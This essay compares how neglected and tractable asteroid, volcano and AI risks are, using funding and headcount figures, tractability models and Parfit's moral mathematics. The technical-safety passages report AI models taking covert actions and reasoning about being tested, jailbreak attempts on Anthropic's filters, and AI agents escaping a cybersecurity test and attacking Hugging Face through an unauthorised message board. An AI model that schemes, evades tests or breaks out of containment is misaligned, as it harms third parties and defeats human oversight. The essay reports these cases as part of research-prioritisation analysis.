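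For asteroids, money is a much better measure than headcount, which would give a very different impression. Since 2016 NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office has averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents (one equals the work of one full-time employee), spread over seven or eight people. In May 2025 only one full-time civil servant was overseeing it, with help from a contractor. But the office pays for telescopes and survey teams in places such as Arizona and Hawaii, and the 4.5 figure doesn't include the people on those teams.

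Even a well-funded field can have gaps that cost little to fix. The inspector general's auditors spoke to staff at two observatories that had put off maintenance. The delays were affecting the observatories' ability to find and track asteroids, and one observatory needed to replace two old cameras. An extra dollar might do more there than the average dollar in a $338 million budget.

### Volcanoes

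Cassidy and Mani, who made the ice-core estimate of how often magnitude 7 eruptions happen, complain that asteroid defence receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year while volcanoes have no coordinated funding. NASA's planetary defence budget is that large only because it includes one telescope. Without the telescope, it is about $40 million a year, and the US Geological Survey's budget for volcano hazards is also in the tens of millions.

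The complaint about coordination is stronger. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide. Every country can use the resulting catalogue, because an asteroid's orbit is the same whoever measures it. Volcano monitoring is more local, and a seismometer on a volcano in Alaska doesn't help people who live near a volcano in Indonesia. No agency is responsible for monitoring the world's volcanoes as NASA does for asteroids, and many volcanoes have few or no instruments.

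How neglected very large eruptions are depends on whether spending on ordinary volcano monitoring is included. One reason to include it is that instruments installed to warn of small eruptions would also detect the unrest before a large one. But monitoring does little about the failed harvests a large eruption could cause on other continents. Counting only money meant for magnitude 7 and 8 eruptions would give a figure far below the monitoring budgets, perhaps close to zero, and the logarithmic model is least reliable near zero.

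Research on how to feed people when the sky darkens would help after a volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, so its cost belongs only partly under volcanoes. Counting the whole cost under one of these dangers makes the others look more neglected than they are.

### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the AI safety field, estimated in September 2025 that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in his 2022 count. He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. For organisations that do not do technical work, he guessed what share of staff worked on AI safety. This gave 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy.

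One academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many researchers do the same work in university departments, or split their time between safety and something else, and the count leaves most of them out. McAleese agreed. He found over 300 researchers on Google Scholar who list AI governance as an interest, compared with 45 three years earlier, which gives some idea of how many such researchers there may be.

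The list also overcounts some groups. It gives 25 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a member of the centre said that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of the most advanced AI. It also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The same member expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems likely, but nobody has measured either.

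Frontier AI companies account for a small part of the total. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Removing all 110 cuts the total to about 1,000. The company figures may well be too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that AI companies' safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which could mean about 300 people. Using 300 instead of 110 gives a total of about 1,300.

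Whether those people should count depends on the danger. Work that reduces a danger makes it less neglected, whoever pays for it, so a company team trying to keep AI under control counts as work on loss of control, but not as work on preventing a seizure of power, which obedient AI could make easier. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their products reliable, so they would do some of this work even if nobody feared a catastrophe. That affects who deserves credit, but the work still leaves less for others to do.

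Governments employ about one in eight of the people in the count. McAleese lists 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 135 in total.

### How much money goes to AI safety

Eleven of the main philanthropic funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The largest amounts, in millions of dollars, are these:

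| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |

The 2026 total is much less certain than it looks. Longview's figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million is a guess at how much will go to what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The total also counts some money twice, because one funder gives it to another to pass on. But without Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, the total would still be about $1.2 billion, more than twice the 2025 total.

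The $1.8 billion figure excludes government and company spending. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so it is better read as an estimate of philanthropy than of total spending.

Who controls the money can matter as much as the amount. In early 2024, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed a major donor, *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* described funding as dramatically concentrated in Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The post suggested that $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as another $1 billion at Open Philanthropy. One reader replied that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very badly. The author answered that if the community had about $20 billion to allocate, a second set of judgements that improved its decisions by 10% would be worth $2 billion.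 Another reader pointed out that the two funders would adjust to each other, so the new one would pay for many projects that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway.

The author conceded that this would reduce the benefit. If the projections are right, funding has become a little less concentrated since then, with Coefficient Giving's share of the eleven funders' total falling from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. Small donors still face a field in which one organisation decides most of what gets funded.

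### Whether spending on AI itself should count against the total

The money going into safety is tiny compared with the money going into AI. Tom's Hardware put the planned capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for 2026 at about $725 billion, most of it for AI. That is about 400 times the philanthropy expected that year. Olson says that investment in safety roles within the companies looks like a rounding error.

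If building AI faster makes it more dangerous, the calculation has to account for development spending in some way other than subtracting it from the safety total. Subtraction would give about minus $723 billion, and because neglectedness is 1/r, a negative r would mean that an extra dollar spent on safety made matters worse. How development spending is included makes a large difference to the result.

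Let s be spending on safety and c be spending on development. Progress, p, may depend on the logarithm of their ratio, so that p = k × ln(s/c) plus a constant, which equals k × ln(s) − k × ln(c) plus the constant. More development then makes the problem worse, but the next safety dollar still solves k/s of it, the same as in a formula without c. In that case, the $725 billion affects how large the danger is but not how neglected it is.

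Another possibility is that safety work competes directly with development, and that p is safety's share of all the money, s/(s + c). The next safety dollar then adds c/(s + c)² to p, which is about 1/c when s is small. Returns barely diminish, since raising safety spending from $550 million to $1.8 billion would reduce the effect of the next dollar by less than 1%. But each dollar solves only about one 725-billionth of the problem, roughly 30 times less than under the earlier assumption that each doubling solves 5%. Under this model, the huge gap between safety and development spending is a reason to expect little from an extra dollar.

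Neither formula has data behind it. The first seems more accurate for work on laws and standards, since campaigners can persuade a legislator without outspending the companies that build data centres. The second may suit research that has to start again with every new system. A large ratio of development to safety spending is therefore weak evidence that safety work is good value for money.

Some safety spending also advances AI capabilities. One of the leaders surveyed before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies. The safety total would still include a grant that trained a researcher who went on to make models more capable.

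### Where leaders in the field want more resources

The same survey asked which parts of the field most needed significantly more resources. The 58 people who answered this question could choose up to three of 14 options. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

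In McAleese's list, the organisations he classes as advocacy groups have 79 people in total, while the technical organisations have 620. With so few people in advocacy, a leader could consider technical research the most valuable work and still want the next dollar to go to advocacy.

Respondents also rated whether each danger deserved more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The danger of people using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of 59 respondents wanted more work on it. The danger of AI systems taking over against human wishes scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on this second danger, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

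The negative score may mean less than it appears to. One critic pointed out that some respondents probably imagined dividing a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another, while others imagined a growing budget and could ask for more of everything. Some of the essays attendees received beforehand also promoted work on human takeover, which may have raised that topic's score. But the preference was not entirely new, since *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* had already suggested in 2024 that the field focused somewhat too much on misaligned AI and should look more at misuse and concentration of power.

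#### People or money

In memos for the 2026 summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field is shorter on talent than on money. According to the 2024 post, donors had less money than before, while the number of AI safety projects worth funding had risen dramatically.

The budget figures fit this reversal, because the money is growing much faster than the number of people. In 2025 the eleven funders gave about $500,000 for each person in McAleese's count. If the headcount grew by 21% in 2026, the annual rate he fitted to the technical organisations, the expected grants would come to about $1.3 million per person. These ratios don't measure pay, because the grants also buy computing power and support academics and campaigns outside the count, while governments and companies pay some of the people in it.

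Particular kinds of people are in short supply. One survey respondent thought recruiting experienced people who could start and lead organisations was much more important than attracting more juniors. In 2024, several people had also reported a shortage of people who can practically get things done. A newcomer with a free evening a week doesn't directly fill that gap, and a donor's $1,000 now adds to a much larger pool of money than it would have two years ago.

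### Whether AI risk is still neglected

Olson finds the balance between safety and development disturbing. According to the 2024 post, especially neglected work was already becoming harder to find. These views are compatible because Olson compares safety spending with the industry, while the framework counts only how much is already going to the problem.

By the framework's measure, AI risk is now less neglected than asteroid risk. Philanthropic funding for AI risk expected in 2026 is about five times NASA's planetary defence budget, or about 45 times if the telescope is excluded from that budget. If both problems followed logarithmic curves with the same k, the next dollar would solve between 1/5 and 1/45 as much of the AI problem as of the asteroid problem. Very large eruptions are probably more neglected than either, though nobody has a reliable total for spending on them.

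People who still call AI risk neglected often mean that spending on it is small relative to the danger. That may well be true, but the importance score already accounts for the size of the danger, so scoring AI as highly neglected for this reason and then multiplying by importance counts the danger twice.

Future spending also counts, because money that arrives before a catastrophe can still pay for some of the work needed. A problem whose budget is about to triple is less neglected than it looks from this year's budget. AI safety appears to be in that position, while NASA plans to cut planetary defence spending once the telescope is built. However, measurements of an asteroid's orbit stay useful for decades, whereas safety research on today's AI systems may not apply to their successors. Past spending on asteroids has therefore reduced the remaining work more than the same amount spent on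 AI safety would have.

The totals also hide large differences within AI safety. Technical research at well-known organisations is hard to call neglected now, since most of the people counted do technical work and leaders rank it tenth for extra resources. Advocacy, with 79 people on McAleese's list, has a stronger claim to be neglected, as does work to stop someone using an obedient AI system to seize power. A donor most worried about such a seizure of power would find far less work under way than $1.8 billion suggests.

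## How to judge what more work would achieve

Extra money for a neglected problem helps only if the work it funds lowers the risk. One way to check is to list every step between the work and a lower risk, then look for evidence that each step works. If every step must succeed, the programme's chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. A programme whose three steps have 90%, 80% and 10% chances succeeds about 7% of the time. Raising the first step to 100% would increase that only to 8%, while raising the last to 20% would increase it to about 14%. Extra effort is therefore often worth most at the weakest step, unless that step can't be improved.

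### How much tractability can vary

In 80,000 Hours' scoring, importance ranges over eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness over six and tractability over four. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that four is too many and that most problems people seriously consider fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

Kwa's baseline is a problem where doubling the resources solves 10% of it. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks most possible things are easier than this. He thinks that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. If a problem is ten times more tractable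 than the baseline, one doubling would solve it completely, but few large, neglected problems are that easy. The range is therefore 1% to 100% per doubling.

In the comments, Kwa gives a model that explains where a figure like 10% might come from. Suppose a problem is solved once spending passes some unknown threshold, which is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering a thousandfold range. That range contains about ten doublings, so each has about a 10% chance of reaching the threshold. A millionfold range contains about twenty doublings, so each has about a 5% chance. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* similarly argues that the less certain people are about how hard a problem is, the less likely their extra effort is to be decisive. But the effect is mild, since going from a thousandfold to a millionfold range only halves the chance.

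The model assumes that some achievable amount of work would solve the problem. If the probability of this is q, tractability is q times the figure above. For example, a problem with a 10% chance per doubling if it is solvable, and a 1% chance of being solvable, gets 0.1% per doubling. Kwa accepts that this is outside his range, which excludes problems that may be impossible and problems that nobody knows how to begin, such as teleportation.

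Readers raised other exceptions. One pointed out that increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a COVID vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a lot. Another had looked into adapting to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund. Kwa's argument is most useful as a check on people who dismiss one cause as thousands of times less tractable than another. They should be able to say what makes the problem nearly impossible, or why the next doubling of resources would achieve unusually little.

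### Asteroids

To protect the Earth from an asteroid, astronomers must find it and calculate whether it will hit, and then somebody must deflect it or evacuate the area.

#### Finding them

NASA has met the goal that Congress set in the 1990s of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km wide. The search removed most of the estimated risk from large asteroids without deflecting any, because none of those found was on course to hit the Earth. If one had been, the search would have given early warning.

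Smaller objects are much harder to find. There are around 25,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, each big enough to devastate a region, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. NASA's inspector general reported that astronomers had found 24% of objects this size by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025. Many of the rest are dark, or approach from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot see them. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres wide on the day it passed closer to the Earth than the Moon.

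NEO Surveyor, the space telescope that takes up most of NASA's planetary defence budget, will look for asteroids by their heat, so it can see dark ones. NASA requires it to find at least two-thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and hopes to reach 90% in twelve. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) reports NASA's estimate that reaching 90% without the telescope would take at least 30 years. The launch is planned for September 2027, and NASA (2026) was still preparing the telescope's sunshade in late October.

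These figures allow a rough test of Kwa's baseline. NASA's programme for finding and tracking near-Earth objects had $41 million in 2025, or about $490 million over twelve years at that rate. The $1.6 billion telescope brings the total to $2.1 billion, which is about two doublings. Without the telescope, steady progress from 45% to 90% over 30 years would reach 63% after twelve. With it, the figure would reach 90% in that time, a gain of about 27 percentage points, or 13 per doubling. The calculation leaves out a large new ground-based observatory, and not all of the $41 million pays for searching, but the result is close to Kwa's 10%.

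#### Calculating the orbit

Asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, tested the second step. A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and within weeks the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which NASA must warn the rest of the government. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object that size or larger, then fell to 1.5% the next day, later to 0.28%, and to 0.004% by the end of the month.

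Astronomers expect the estimated chance of a hit to rise and then collapse when an asteroid narrowly misses the Earth, as the European Space Agency explained at the time (ESA 2025). After early observations, the asteroid could be anywhere in a long strip of space on the date in question. If the strip is 1.3 million km long and includes the Earth, which is about 13,000 km wide, the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. Better observations might shorten the strip to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Once the strip is short enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

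A small chance remained that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, and it had grown to about 4% when the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that it will pass the Moon at a distance of more than 20,000 km. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the same observations rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

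#### Deflecting them

In September 2022, NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, each orbit would have become about 7 minutes shorter. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that it became 33 minutes shorter, give or take one. The crash threw rock backwards, and the recoil gave the asteroid an extra push in the direction the spacecraft was travelling.

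Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the impact slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second. That is 2.2 to 4.9 times the slowing that the spacecraft's momentum alone would have caused, depending on the asteroid's density. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) puts the density near the bottom of the range in the 2023 paper, which suggests a multiple closer to 2 than to 5. It also reports that the impact slowed Dimorphos and its companion asteroid in their orbit around the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second, the first measured human change to such an orbit.

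A change in speed of a few millimetres per second is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. Slowing an asteroid shrinks its orbit slightly, so it completes each lap sooner. Over many laps, its position shifts by about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time. A change of 2.7 millimetres per second shifts it by roughly 6,400 km, the radius of the Earth, after 25 years. A single DART-sized impact on a lone asteroid like Dimorphos would therefore need decades of warning, though a heavier spacecraft or several of them would need less. Early detection is more valuable because deflection depends on it.

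DART did not show that anyone could deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity as a whole. At the same density, an asteroid 1 km wide has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same impact would change its speed only about 1/290 as much. Nuclear explosions might work on larger objects, but crashing a spacecraft is the only method NASA has demonstrated. Asteroids also won't all respond as Dimorphos did. Before ESA's Hera spacecraft reached it in late 2026, scientists disagreed about whether the impact would leave a crater or change the asteroid's shape. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that one face is now a crater as wide as the asteroid itself, that Dimorphos is tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders surround Dimorphos and Didymos, the larger asteroid it orbits.

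### Volcanoes

Nobody can yet prevent an eruption, so work on volcanoes either moves people out of the way or limits what happens afterwards.

Monitoring has a good record on ordinary eruptions. Before Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, Philippine and American scientists detected the unrest, and the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people. The US Geological Survey estimates that this saved at least 5,000 lives. But warnings don't always lead to evacuation. In 1985, mudflows from Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero, although scientists had published a map weeks earlier showing the town was in danger.

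Monitoring is proven, but it solves a limited part of the problem, because evacuation does little for people on other continents who lose their harvests. In Vasco Grilo's figures for Tambora, about a third of the deaths happened near the volcano, and many of those came from hunger and disease rather than the eruption itself. If a modern magnitude 7 eruption followed the same pattern, even a perfect evacuation would prevent less than a third of the deaths.

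The rest depends on food. About a third of the world's cereals go to feed animals, and in an emergency people could eat much of that grain instead. Stocks would also cover several months, though a few countries hold most of them. Trade is less reliable. When India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008, the world price roughly tripled without a major harvest failure. An agreement to keep exports flowing would cost little, but no one knows whether governments would honour it while their own people were going hungry.

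Researchers have also proposed foods that need little sunlight or tolerate cold, such as seaweed, crops in simple greenhouses and sugar made from wood. People already produce all of these on some scale, but no one has tested whether production could expand fast enough. These foods would also help after other disasters, so their value doesn't depend on how often super-eruptions happen, which is disputed.

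Other proposals would act on the climate or the volcano directly. One is to offset the cooling after an eruption by releasing short-lived greenhouse gases, but someone would have to produce enormous quantities quickly and stop at the right moment. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory suggested cooling the magma under Yellowstone by pumping water through deep boreholes. They put the cost at about $3.5 billion, but the magma would take thousands of years to cool. Drilling could conceivably disturb the magma, although drillers in Hawaii in 2005 and Iceland in 2009 hit magma by accident without causing an eruption.

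Volcanologists don't know what would make a large magma chamber safe, so research on controlling eruptions is, in Kwa's terms, close to having no plan of attack. Lara Mani, who helped make the ice-core estimate of eruption rates, points out that deflecting an asteroid also once seemed inconceivable, but physicists already knew how a collision would change an asteroid's motion. A little money to look for a plan may be worthwhile, but doubling it is unlikely to solve 10% of the problem.

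### AI

For asteroids, the physical steps work, and the doubt is mostly about time and scale. With AI, we first have to ask whether anybody can change its course at all, which is the q in the calculation above. Someone who is 90% sure that competition makes the outcome inevitable should rate AI work as a tenth as tractable as they would if they were sure people could change the outcome. They should rate its tractability as zero only if they are certain that the outcome is inevitable.

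#### Whether people can restrain a technology

The simultaneous inventions that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil cite, such as the telephone, are weak evidence about deliberate restraint because nobody was trying to prevent them. Technologies that governments or scientists did try to hold back are better evidence.

- Nuclear weapons: in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspectors track the enriched uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, though American protection of its allies and the cost of a weapons programme also kept the number down.
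- Biological weapons: a treaty of 1972 banned them, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty provided for no inspectors.
- Gene splicing: in 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed on safety rules, and the work resumed.
- Gene-edited babies: after He Jiankui announced the first ones in 2018, a Chinese court jailed him for three years. China was willing to restrain its own scientists, at least where little money or military power was at stake.

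For someone who wants to lower the risk, it is a large success that nine countries have nuclear weapons instead of 25, even if treaties deserve only part of the credit. Barnett and colleagues nonetheless count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint. None of these technologies was expected to be as profitable as AI, which supports the determinists' claim that restraint fails when the advantage is large. The cases suggest that permanently abstaining from AI is unlikely, but they give more reason to hope that governments could delay it, limit who builds it, or make its builders follow safety rules.

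#### The race with China

In the prisoner's dilemma that Basu uses, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Whether this describes the United States and China depends on how dangerous each thinks racing is. Suppose each gains 6 if both go slowly, while a country that races alone gains 10 and its rival gains nothing. Suppose racing also leads to a loss of control with probability p, in which case each country loses 100. A country that races alone can then expect 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which is less than 6 once p is above about 4%. Above that probability, neither country gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly.

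If the rival is already racing, though, the danger exists anyway, and a country that slows down may only fall behind. Both countries racing and both going slowly are then stable outcomes, and each side most needs proof that the other has slowed. Wiblin similarly says that a treaty would be far easier, and strongly in both countries' interest, if China also found the race unacceptably dangerous.

The example applies only to disasters that would hurt both countries. Loss of control is one, since it matters little whose system caused it. A seizure of power is different, because each government may fear the other's victory more than an accident. Persuading leaders that AI is powerful without persuading them that it is hard to control could therefore make the race worse.

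#### What the concentration of supply makes possible

Verifying that a rival has slowed down is easier when the industry depends on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. The largest data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count chips and monitor data centres, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Wiblin thinks a middle power could influence others by declaring the race a national emergency. The Netherlands could do more, because it decides where ASML may export its machines.

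The United States has used its power over the supply of chips since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, with mixed results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on many reasoning tests, after training on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, which shows that a government able to restrict chips doesn't always want to.

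The control also weakens over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $10 billion now would cost about $160 million in four years, even if chip prices didn't fall. Limits on hardware can give people years to do something else, but probably not decades.

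Skilled staff are harder to control than chips because they can change employers or countries, and others can learn their methods from published papers. The concentration of supply is good evidence that determined governments could slow frontier AI, but it isn't evidence that they will choose to.

#### Technical safety research

Even if people can change AI's course, technical research still has to find a method that reduces dangerous behaviour in tests. The method must also keep working in everyday use and on more capable systems, and companies have to adopt it.

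Researchers have made clear progress on the first of these steps. Early in 2025 Anthropic reported on filters that check users' questions and its model's answers to block help with weapons of mass destruction. In automated tests, the filters cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a version of the filters that February, four people completed all eight levels of the challenge. Filters like these make misuse harder, but they don't protect a model that anyone can download and modify.

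Results on loss of control are harder to interpret. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert action before it acted. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that such reasoning itself lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

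An incident in July 2026 gave more reason for doubt about everyday use. OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack after communicating through an unauthorised message board. The incident shows that a leading company's combined precautions could not contain its own systems, but it doesn't show that the 2025 training method fails, because it wasn't a trial of that method.

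No test can yet show whether today's methods will work on much more capable systems. DART moved a small asteroid, so it didn't directly test whether the method would work on a large one, but physicists can calculate how the effect changes with mass. AI researchers have no equivalent formula. Technical safety work is well past the stage of having no plan, which makes a tractability within Kwa's range plausible, but the evidence isn't enough to determine where in the range it falls.

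#### Regulation

Regulation, too, works only if legislators pass a law that covers the dangerous systems, companies obey it, and obeying it makes a catastrophe less likely.

Legislators have already passed such laws. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce the most severe risks and to report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The section on votes and campaigns covers how much public pressure contributed to laws like these.

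There is little evidence that the laws reduce risk. Neither requires a company to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, and a $1 million fine is small for companies that spend billions. Both laws applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so duties to disclose problems evidently do not prevent all of them. The laws may still have value, because governments can learn from compulsory reports what is going wrong, which could lead to stricter rules. Nobody has tried stronger measures, such as compulsory tests that can block a release, on frontier AI for long enough to judge them.

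### Work that could make things worse

The hundredfold range applies to problems on which more work helps. Some work may do harm, which is a serious objection in the case of AI safety. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race to develop AI.

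Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has replied that the work brought powerful AI forward only a little, because companies had strong reasons to develop something similar and would soon have done so. He also thinks that later safety research needed it. His reply is reasonable, but if companies would soon have developed the method anyway, the safety benefit of inventing it early was also small. This is an argument for research that companies have little reason to pay for, such as tests designed to expose deception, over research that makes their products more useful.

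Safety work can also reassure people who ought to be worried. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general ability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. A regulator might stop looking for problems once a model had passed a weak test. But safety work can also give the public more reason to worry, as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack did. The effect depends largely on whether testers are free to publish bad results.

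It is unclear how common harmful work is. One reader of Kwa's essay reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who has made grants in AI governance at Open Philanthropy, thinks almost all the governance projects he examines are as likely to do harm as good. This report is second-hand, and it describes the projects he examined rather than those he funded. Still, his view is some evidence, because his job gave him reasons to be optimistic about the field.

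Asteroid work could also create danger. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a technology able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The danger seems remote, because an attacker would need a suitable asteroid and years of uninterrupted work, and would probably suffer from the impact too. Finding asteroids adds much less to this danger than developing ways to deflect them does, and preparing food supplies adds nothing.

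An uncertain sign lowers expected value even when the possible benefit is large. If a project has probability p of doing an amount of good G, and otherwise does harm H, its expected value is:

p × G − (1 − p) × H

When G and H are equal, this simplifies to (2p − 1) × G. A project that is certain to help is worth G, one with a 75% chance of helping is worth half as much, and one with a 55% chance is worth a tenth as much. Suppose doubling the spending on some kind of AI work would solve 10% of the problem if it helps and make it 10% worse if it doesn't. At a 55% chance of helping, the expected gain is only 1% of the problem per doubling, the bottom of Kwa's range. If the possible harm were twice the possible gain, the expected value at the same 55% chance would be negative.

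It can therefore be worth finding out whether a project will do good or harm before expanding it. A project with an even chance of doing G of good or the same amount of harm is worth nothing on average. If a cheap trial could reliably reveal the outcome first, a funder would go ahead only in the good case, and the project would be worth half of G, less the cost of the trial. Much AI policy cannot be tested this way, because a law or a public campaign is hard to reverse and its effects on a race between companies may take years to appear.

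## How to work out one person's share of a collective result

Doubling the work on a problem as large as AI risk takes thousands of people, and someone with a free evening is only one of them. Whether that person's letter to Congress is worth writing depends on how likely it is to change the outcome and how large the change would be. If a million people wrote about AI, the outcome would almost certainly be the same with 999,999, but in the unlikely case that one letter made the difference, the change may be very large. The sceptic's premise that one more vote, letter or donation does not change what companies and governments do leaves out this unlikely case.

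### Why dividing up the credit doesn't work

Giving each of the million writers a millionth of the credit can overstate or understate each writer's share, as the philosopher Derek Parfit shows in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He calls this method a mistake in moral mathematics.

Dividing a collective result equally among the people who contribute to it can lead one of them to the wrong choice. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five stand on the platform, each one's equal share is 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, the ten others die and no more miners are saved. Now suppose that only four people are available, and one of them could save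 50 lives elsewhere. An equal share of the miners is 25 lives, which is less than 50, but if that person leaves, all hundred miners die.

Parfit judges an act by its counterfactual effect, so each of the four people on the platform counts as saving 100 lives, with the help of the others. Counterfactual effects therefore don't have to add up to the total. For example, several campaign groups could each truthfully tell donors that the same law would have failed without them.

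The rule has an awkward consequence when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference, given what the other does, yet both plainly act wrongly. In 1984 Parfit concluded that an act can be right or wrong because it belongs to a set of acts whose combined effects are good or harmful. That would give people a reason to join a campaign even if it was bound to succeed without them. He changed his mind in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "we never need to appeal to these effects". If he was right the second time, the case for writing a letter has to rest on the chance that this particular letter makes a difference.

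### Thresholds

Many decisions change only when a count reaches a threshold. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order. But a customer who doesn't know the day's count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more birds. On average, each purchase therefore adds one chicken to the butcher's orders (1/25 × 25), the same as if he replaced each bird individually. The crate size doesn't matter, because a larger crate lowers the chance of triggering an order in the same proportion as it raises the number of birds ordered.

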